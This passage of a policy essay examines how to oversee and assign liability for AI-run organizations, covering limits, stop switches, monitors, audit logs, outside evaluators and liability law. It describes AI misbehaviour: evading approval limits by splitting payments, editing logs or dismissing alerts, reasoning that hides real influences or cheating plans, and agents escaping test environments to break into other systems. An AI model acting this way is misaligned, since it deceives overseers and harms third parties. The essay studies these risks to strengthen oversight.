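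Every prescription in these pilots is issued under a human physician's license. In Nolla's last stage, up to nine in ten could carry the name of a physician who has never looked at them. The state has explained, for renewals, that physicians approve an order either directly or through the protocol they set for the AI. That counts as supervision if the physicians wrote the protocol and can change it. If the company wrote it and hired someone to sign, the physician would be supervising in little more than name.

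Critics want more review. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot and complained that the state had not consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state now presents proposals to a working group of the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected in May that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

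Continuous review would be excessive for acne cream, mainly because Nolla's AI has such a limited role. It chooses only from approved topical treatments, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. A severe adverse event or critical failure also returns the whole system to full physician review. Nolla therefore has to keep enough physicians available to handle every patient at short notice, which becomes expensive as the service grows. The state should also return Nolla to the first stage whenever the company changes the underlying model, because agreement with the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

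### Supervising without reading every decision

Defenders of AI-run organizations can fairly reply that nobody supervises a large company by reading all its decisions. A bank's chief executive sets lending limits, looks at totals, investigates complaints and relies on auditors rather than reviewing individual loans. People who work with AI agents seem to move toward this kind of supervision on their own. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding tool let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent and also interrupted it more often. This is a supplier's study of its own product, but it suggests that fewer approvals need not mean less attention.

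The reply is right about how to supervise, but the chief executive's methods work partly because her staff can object, resign or go to the regulator. An AI-run lender has few people who can do this, so its officer depends more on her tools.

Limits are the most dependable of these, because they work even when nobody is watching. The lender might cap each loan at €5,000 and total lending at €10 million a day. Separate software should enforce the caps so that the AI cannot change them. Whoever sets the limits also has to anticipate ways around them. If the AI needs approval for payments above €500, it could make ten payments of €490, whether or not it meant to avoid the rule. Limits also catch only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of beforehand, so a cap on loan size would not prevent discrimination.

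An officer with a stop switch also needs an alarm so that she knows when to use it. The lender's AI makes a decision about every 1.7 seconds around the clock, so if she answers an alarm an hour late, about 2,000 more decisions may need to be reversed. Fast systems should instead pause automatically, for example when refusals or complaints rise suddenly, and only a human should be able to lift the pause. Regular stop tests would show whether the company can survive a pause.

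Sampling becomes much more useful if the officer concentrates on the riskiest decisions. If 500 of the lender's daily decisions carry most of the risk, slightly more than three reviewers could read them all. Someone other than the AI should choose the cases, and reviewers should see the original documents and reach their own view before they see the AI's. The company should also plant known faults among the cases, as airports do when they send fake weapons through security scanners. The officer and the regulator could then measure what share of the planted faults is caught, and an officer who approves everything would fail the test within days.

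Other AI systems can read all 50,000 decisions, which no affordable human team could do. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of the confused names and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good decisions. It would find 45 of the day's 50 mistakes, far more than the officer's sample would. But it would also raise about 500 false alarms, and checking all the alerts would take more than three people. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.23 percent for one officer, who can make 160 checks, to review every alert. Otherwise she would have to ignore most alerts or hand them to another AI.

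A monitor can also share the weaknesses of the system it watches. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the monitor from a second supplier therefore protects against shared errors less than one might expect, though it removes one supplier's power over both systems.

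The officer can test a monitor by planting faults for it to find, as she would with human reviewers. She should be able to change its settings without asking the firm that supplies the AI manager. She also needs to see what the monitor flagged and what happened next. If the AI manager can dismiss the alerts or edit the record of them, it can hide problems from her.

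## Records and audits of what the AI did

If the lender's AI can edit its own records, it can mislead the officer and also any refused applicant, regulator or court that depends on them. An audit duty is meant to prevent this by requiring the organization to keep records and have someone independent check them. Each step of that process can become a formality, and the law has to settle what the organization logs, who keeps the logs, who may inspect them, what standard the inspector applies, who pays the inspector and what happens after a bad result.

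### Keeping the record

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Both the supplier and the organization using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can demand to see them. These requirements, like the rules on human oversight, will not apply to the lender until December 2027.

Six months of the lender's decisions produce about nine million records. The lender's officer might still take more than two years to come across a rare fault, and by then the company could lawfully have deleted most of the evidence.

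The log also has to include what went into each decision. The lender might record that the AI refused an application at 2:14 p.m. but leave out the documents it read, its instructions that day and the version of the model. An auditor who had all of these could run the decision again with a different name on the application, which nobody can do with a human loan officer. Blycha and colleagues also point out that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each AI system to an identified legal person.

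Software can make later tampering with a log obvious. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry. The company can also deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider every day. These measures show whether anyone has altered the log since, but not whether it was true or complete when recorded, so software that the AI cannot change should do the recording. Delaware's draft bill on AI-managed companies has its own rules on signed records.

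Under the AI Act, suppliers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in lending and hiring, check their own systems against the rules and declare that the systems comply. The Act does not require an outside auditor for these systems.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for racial and gender bias each year. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

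The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

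The study could not show that any of the other 373 employers, which had posted no audit, broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it does any of these. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law didn't apply or might be breaking it, and an outsider can't tell which. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

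An AI-run company whose software hired people by itself would clearly need an audit. But the company could avoid one by paying someone to glance at each application and claiming that this person's impression counted for more than the software's score, which outsiders could not easily disprove.

The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors told researchers on a companion study that many tools on the market, possibly most, would score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

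A bad audit result could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, so employers have good reason to hide it, even though the law sets no passing score and does not require them to fix or drop a biased tool. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client that breaking the audit law is the cheaper risk.

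Enforcement has not changed that calculation much. The law relies on complaints, and job seekers can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to the website AI Audits USA. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

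A better law would require every large employer to file an annual statement of whether and how it uses such software. Failing to file would itself be a violation. Auditors could also send their results straight to a public register, so that an employer could not pay for an audit and then withhold the results.

### Searching complete logs

In some ways an AI-run company should be easier to audit than an ordinary one, because an AI agent can leave a record of every message and action, while human managers settle things in unrecorded conversations and forget what they said. But proof of what such a company intended could be spread over millions or billions of documents, according to Markovic's summary of Hoel and Aguirre.

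Even a well-funded, expert company can miss incidents in its own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns Claude models that broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

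Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. One person spending three minutes on each of the 9.2 million would have needed about 250 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI, despite the risk that the reviewer would share the blind spots of the AI under review. Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing files for an outsider. By then the incident was more than six months old, so a company that kept its logs only for the EU minimum might already have deleted the records.

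Auditors who test the model instead of reading the logs would miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, testing the Claude model behind Luna would not have revealed that the shop's attendance policy was no longer in Luna's memory.

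### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may leave out what caused the decision. An auditor who reads it to learn why the lender's AI refused somebody may not find the real reason.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1.

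In a 2025 study, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave AI models realistic hiring tasks and varied the candidates' apparent race and gender. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so an auditor could have found it only by comparing outcomes.

METR reported in 2025 that when a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the model's reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence of a long plan, such as a scheme to hide losses, than of a quick judgment, such as which applicant seems more reliable.

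Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that if they penalized a model for writing down its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing them down. So it matters whether a developer's training rewards or punishes what the reasoning contains. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its models' reasoning had been under this kind of pressure "quite a lot", as Mowshowitz puts it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A business that rents the model could not discover this from its own logs. In November 2026 it was still an open question whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its own controls. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, describes a project at OpenAI that made this question one of its four topics that month.

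Hoel and Aguirre want to ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, because some developers are training models to reason in formats that are harder to follow. A ban would protect a useful source of evidence. But a company could comply by having its model produce fluent text that had little to do with the decision, and legislators would struggle to define reasoning, since every model also does a lot of unreadable arithmetic. An auditor can partly check whether the text matters by altering some of it and seeing whether the decision changes. A law that required companies to allow this test would be more useful than one that only required legible text.

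### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor of an AI-run company will often have questions that only the model's supplier can answer. In late 2026 outside evaluators gained much better access to two of the largest suppliers, although both granted it voluntarily.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that an auditor can reach a tentative judgment from documents alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July, as Anthropic had said.

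They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

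An auditor of the AI-run lender might similarly conclude that it is unlikely to lose more than €10 million in a day because separate software caps its lending, not because anybody has shown the AI to be reliable. That finding is useful, but it holds only until somebody raises the cap.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team now had "employee-like" access. Six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Through this access, METR found that Anthropic's public and private reports differed. The public report said that AI had sped up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible, and METR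 calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. That right is valuable because it lets readers tell an unsupported conclusion from one whose evidence was withheld.

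OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI can request redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted copy. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report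 that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but doubts that it meets Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### Who picks the auditor, and what the auditor can lose

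Financial auditors have long faced the problem of staying independent of the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work there, so it risked losing a large client if it audited honestly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the fees.

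| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the public sees | What a bad finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | Impact ratios, if the employer posts them | No duty to change the software |
| METR at Anthropic | The two agree | METR takes no fee | Conclusions, with redactions | Nothing automatic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The two agree, and OpenAI approves the staff | Transluce takes no fee | Findings on released models, with redactions | A report to a board committee |
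| Audit of a US listed company | Independent directors | The company | The auditor's opinion and the accounts | A duty to report suspected illegality, in serious cases as far as the regulator |

Working without a fee helps, but it does not make an evaluator fully independent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its analysis. That seems minor. Evaluators' need for the company's permission to come back is a greater worry, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies shaped how METR worked. METR (2026) still criticized Anthropic in May, finding that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report did not support the report's conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

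The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories to receive an assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random re-checks. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the fee mattered. A regulator could make all of these changes for audits of AI-run organizations. It could fund the audits with a levy on those organizations and check the auditors' work by planting known faults in the logs.

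Financial auditors can also lose a great deal of money. In 2018 a US judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million for failing to detect the fraud that helped cause Colonial Bank's collapse, and PwC later settled for $335 million. But that claim belonged to the failed bank, and outsiders usually find it harder to win such claims. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on the audit when buying shares. Under that approach, if an AI-run company had one owner, only that owner could sue a careless auditor, and an owner who wanted a clean report would have no reason to sue.

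Legislators could let injured customers sue the auditor directly, but they would have to cap the damages. The few groups able to audit advanced AI are small, and some are nonprofits, so unlimited liability would probably drive them away. A duty to report would burden auditors much less. For example, an auditor who found that an AI-run lender had disabled its spending caps would have to tell the regulator within a day, and the regulator could stop new lending until a second auditor had checked the repair.

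## Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm

Suppose an AI-run company operates a warehouse. Its AI stacks lithium batteries too close together, they catch fire, and the fire does $10 million of damage to the neighbors. Complete logs may show exactly what the AI did. But if the company has only $1 million, the neighbors will lose most of their money unless they can collect from someone else. They could try five sources:

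| Who might pay | Legal route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Negligence, or its contracts | It may have too little money |
| Its owners | Piercing the corporate veil | Courts usually respect limited liability |
| A platform that set up and runs the AI | Negligence | It can blame the company or the developer |
| The developer of the AI model | Product liability or negligence | The neighbors have to prove a defect or carelessness |
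| An insurer | The company's policy | The policy may be too small or exclude AI |

Whoever puts an AI system to work is its deployer. Here that means the company, and perhaps the platform too.

### What the neighbors have to prove

Under agency law, an employer pays for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If a human manager causes the harm, the victims have to prove only that the manager was careless. An AI is not a person and cannot be an employee, so this rule does not clearly apply to it. The victims may instead have to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, instructing or checking the AI. A company might therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with AI.

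A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes to close this gap by making a company that deploys an AI liable for the AI's actions as if the company had taken them itself. Where liability depends on intent, courts would ask whether the AI had that intent. This would be hard to establish because models' written reasoning often omits what influenced them.

The Air Canada case shows how a claim against the company can succeed under existing law. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) recounts that the tribunal called the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, according to Mondaq's *It was my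 chatbot, not me*. The ruling therefore rested on the airline's own carelessness and did not make it automatically liable for whatever its software did.

Carelessness is easier to prove in some cases than in others. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software. Fault is harder to infer from a warehouse fire, because fires also happen in well-run warehouses.

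California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from using the defense that it caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, calls it "largely preemptive" because no court had yet ruled on that defense.

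TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability (liability without fault). The enacted text does not go that far, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault. A company barred from arguing that the AI acted on its own can therefore make a similar argument, that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. This would probably fail for a battery fire, a well-known danger, but it might work for a more unusual harm.

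AB 316 also lets defendants blame each other. Suppose a jury puts 90 percent of the fault on the warehouse company and 10 percent on the developer. If the company has no money, the developer could still have to pay for all the destroyed buildings under California's general rules, but only 10 percent of any damages for pain and suffering.

The neighbors could also sue the developer under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The neighbors would have to show that the AI was defective, not just that it made a mistake. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. In the EU, a new directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Under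 the directive, courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. But only individuals can be compensated under it, so a business next door would need a different claim.

### A company with too little to lose

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes also has less reason to prevent it, as the economist Steven Shavell showed. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A firm with assets K that causes harm H with probability p has an expected liability of

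p × min(K, H),

where min(K, H) is the smaller of the two.

Suppose the warehouse company can spend $100,000 a year on fire safety to cut the yearly risk of the $10 million fire from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Assume it is liable for any fire, whether or not it was careless. If it could pay in full, this spending would reduce its expected liability from $200,000 to $50,000 a year, so it would save $150,000 by spending $100,000.

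If the company has only $1 million, its expected liability is $20,000 a year without the safety measures and $5,000 with them. The measures would reduce its expected liability by only $15,000, which is less than they cost. On average, skipping them leaves the company $85,000 a year better off and its neighbors $135,000 worse off.

Under strict liability, the company needs about $6.7 million in assets before the safety measures pay for themselves. Under a negligence rule it needs only $5 million, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing after a fire, whereas under strict liability it still pays for any fires that happen. Negligence is therefore the better rule for a poorly funded company, provided that courts can tell whether it took care.

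Having too little money to pay for the harm they cause also encourages companies to start businesses that do more harm than good. If the warehouse earned $80,000 a year before safety and fire costs, it would be one of these businesses, because those costs average $150,000 even with the safety measures. The owners would still open it, because they would expect to pay only $20,000 for fires.

Human managers do not always follow this calculation, because they may live nearby, fear prison or not want to burn down anyone's house. An AI instructed only to maximize profit might follow it more closely, unless its developer has trained it to give weight to other people's safety or the law can aim penalties at the AI's goals.

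### One business, a hundred companies

Courts mostly pierce the corporate veil when shielding the owners from liability would be unfair and the owners either treated the company's money as their own or gave the company far too little. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 reported American cases, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent. That figure overstates a victim's chances, because many people with weak claims never sue.

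*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how owners can use separate companies to limit their personal liability. William Carlton owned ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum required insurance of $10,000 per cab. After one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, New York's highest court held that splitting the fleet was not enough to make Carlton personally liable. The court thought the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low.

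California can be stricter. Its Supreme Court said in *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961) that owners are personally liable if they provide too little capital and "actively participate in the conduct of corporate affairs". The second condition could make it harder for victims of AI-run companies to recover damages from the least attentive owners, who could argue that they left everything to the AI and did not participate.

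An AI could form a hundred companies in an afternoon, whereas Carlton needed a lawyer to form each of his. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents an economic analysis of this problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when it is compatible with taking the right amount of care. The analysis is about AI systems that are themselves legal persons, but much of it also applies to ordinary companies run by AI.

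Its first result is that rules requiring a minimum amount of capital per company become ineffective when companies cost almost nothing to create. Suppose the warehouse business has 100 storage units, each of which could cause a $1 million fire. If one company owns them all and has $10 million, the victims of a single fire can collect in full. If the owner instead forms 100 companies with $100,000 each, those victims can collect only a tenth of their losses, although the owner has invested just as much and every company meets a $100,000 minimum. Zucca finds that companies with a few units each still give the owner most of this protection from liability.

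Zucca's second result concerns companies that run on the same AI model, where one defect can harm customers of every company at once. Insurance normally works because accidents are mostly independent. An insurer covering 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million accident, expects about ten claims a year and very rarely sees more than 20, so $20 million is nearly always enough. If the companies share a defect, so that each year there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 have an accident together, each company's risk is the same as before, but the insurer needs $1 billion to cover the claims.

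Shared defects also make the developer's precautions matter more than the deployers', yet under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a lender makes loans and sells most of the risk to investors. The developer is like the lender, but the victims, unlike investors, never agreed to take on the risk and cannot set a price for it. For a sense of scale, regulators generally require the lender to keep at least 5 percent of the risk, though that rule has a different purpose. In Zucca's model, the developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that deployers cannot pay, and the full harm from its defects if nobody can observe its safety work.

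A third result is that capital rules modeled on insurance regulation might not reward developers for making rare failures even less likely. EU insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the year. If a shared failure has a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year, it falls within the remaining 0.5 percent, so a similar rule might require no capital for it. A developer that cut the chance to 0.1 percent would then save no money, even though it had prevented most of the expected harm.

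Zucca would combine three changes:

- courts would add up liability across all companies under common control;
- developers would be liable for harm from defects in their models and would hold capital to pay for it;
- regulators would judge capital rules by whether they encourage care, as well as by whether they keep companies solvent.

The first change would have dealt with Carlton's taxis. It would be harder to apply if one platform's AI ran 1,000 companies for 1,000 unrelated owners, because a court would have to decide whether a shared AI manager counts as common control. Owners could also hide common control by putting the companies in other people's names.

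### Four ways to make someone pay

The warehouse example also shows how well different rules encourage care. The table again assumes that the company is liable for any fire:

| Rule | Yearly saving from the $100,000 of safety measures | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| None; the company has $1 million | $15,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $5 million | $75,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $7 million | $105,000 | Yes |
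| Full insurance, and the insurer can check for safety measures | $150,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot check | $0 | No |
| Liability for an owner with at least $10 million | $150,000 | Yes |

A minimum capital requirement is the simplest remedy, and Delaware's draft bill on AI-managed companies includes a capital rule. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a version for individual AI agents, based on the Roman peculium. The peculium was property that a master let an enslaved person manage, and it generally limited the master's liability for that person's business debts. An AI agent would similarly have registered capital or insurance behind it.

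Minimum capital requirements keep out useful businesses along with reckless ones. A warehouse that earns $300,000 a year before safety and fire costs is worth having, but its owner may not be able to raise $7 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, therefore concludes that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. That leaves victims with part of the loss even when every business obeys the rule. A legislature would also have to set a lower minimum for gift shops than for warehouses, or most gift shops would have to close.

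Compulsory insurance is easier on small companies than a capital requirement, because they pay a premium each year instead of raising all the capital in advance. It has to be compulsory because a company with $1 million has little reason to insure against a $10 million loss, when nine-tenths of the premium would cover damages it would never have paid. If an insurer could check the company's safety measures, it might charge $200,000 a year without them and $50,000 with them, which would give the company a reason to buy them.

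But if an insurer can't tell whether a company is careful, it will charge the same premium either way, and the company will have even less reason to take care than it had without insurance. An insurer could demand an AI-run company's logs and watch a test of whether its AI can be stopped, but an update to the underlying model could change the risk overnight at every company the insurer covers. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. If no insurer sells this coverage, a law requiring AI-run companies to buy it would in effect ban them.

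Legislators could also make owners liable without asking courts to pierce the corporate veil. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay for harm to outsiders in proportion to their shares. California had a similar rule for company debts until 1931, and its companies still found investors. This rule would suit an AI-run company with one rich owner well, since the owner could pay for the safety measures.

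Rich owners would respond to the rule by selling to poor ones, or by paying someone with no savings to hold the shares. The rule would also fail for a zero-member LLC, which has no owners to hold liable. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose requiring every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, who could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This would ensure that each company has an owner, but that owner might still be too poor to pay damages.

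Developer liability avoids both problems if the developer is large and easy to find. The developer can also fix a defect once for every customer, which a thousand small warehouse companies can't do. Lior thinks that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with deployers taking a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk of physical harm, according to Lawfare. The dispute is over whether they should also pay for harm they took reasonable care to avoid. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School thinks the law should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives and carries strict liability (*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, instead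 defends negligence, with qualifications, partly because it better accounts for the benefits that risky activities bring to other people.

The best argument against strict liability for developers is probably that it may lead them to withhold models that would benefit people overall, because they would pay for all the harm from a model but earn only part of the value it creates. A developer might also refuse to serve small warehouses, or charge careful and careless customers the same because it can't tell them apart. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download couldn't monitor users or charge them for the risk.

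A negligence rule works well only if courts can judge what precautions a developer took and should have taken. If they can't, a developer can skimp on safety and still look careful, which is why in Zucca's model it must then pay for all the harm. Evaluators with good access to developers would therefore strengthen the case for negligence. Neither negligence nor full liability can make a developer pay more than it is worth, and a big enough disaster would cost more than even a very large company could pay.

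### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This allegation would counter a defense that AB 316 still allows, that the company could not have foreseen the harm.

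The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 times it had lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

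Bonta relies on two laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state stop a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. California courts have applied the term "nuisance" broadly, though it may seem an odd description of software testing. In 2017, for example, an appeals court upheld a ruling that made former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up old houses.

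The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the two defendants could owe up to $400,000 in penalties, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

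The suit tests whether a developer is legally responsible for what its agents do. It is a fairly easy case because OpenAI both built the models and ran the agents, so it has no customer to blame. A victory for the state would not establish that a developer must pay when an AI run by a customer causes harm. The state is not seeking damages, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses. The case could still produce evidence about OpenAI's precautions, which later claimants could use to argue that a developer had been negligent.

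A Florida suit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, may be more informative about developers whose customers decide how to use their AI. It alleges negligence and strict liability and seeks damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct" as OpenAI's chief executive. If that claim succeeds, executives at AI developers will have reason to worry that they, as well as their companies, could have to pay damages.

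## Company forms written for AI managers: Delaware and Argentina

Most rules about who pays for harm caused by a company assume that people manage it, so courts have to stretch them to fit an AI. Delaware and Argentina are considering bills that would let AI run a company openly. Delaware's is more cautious. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and test it in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary program in which approved companies operate under supervision with some rules waived.

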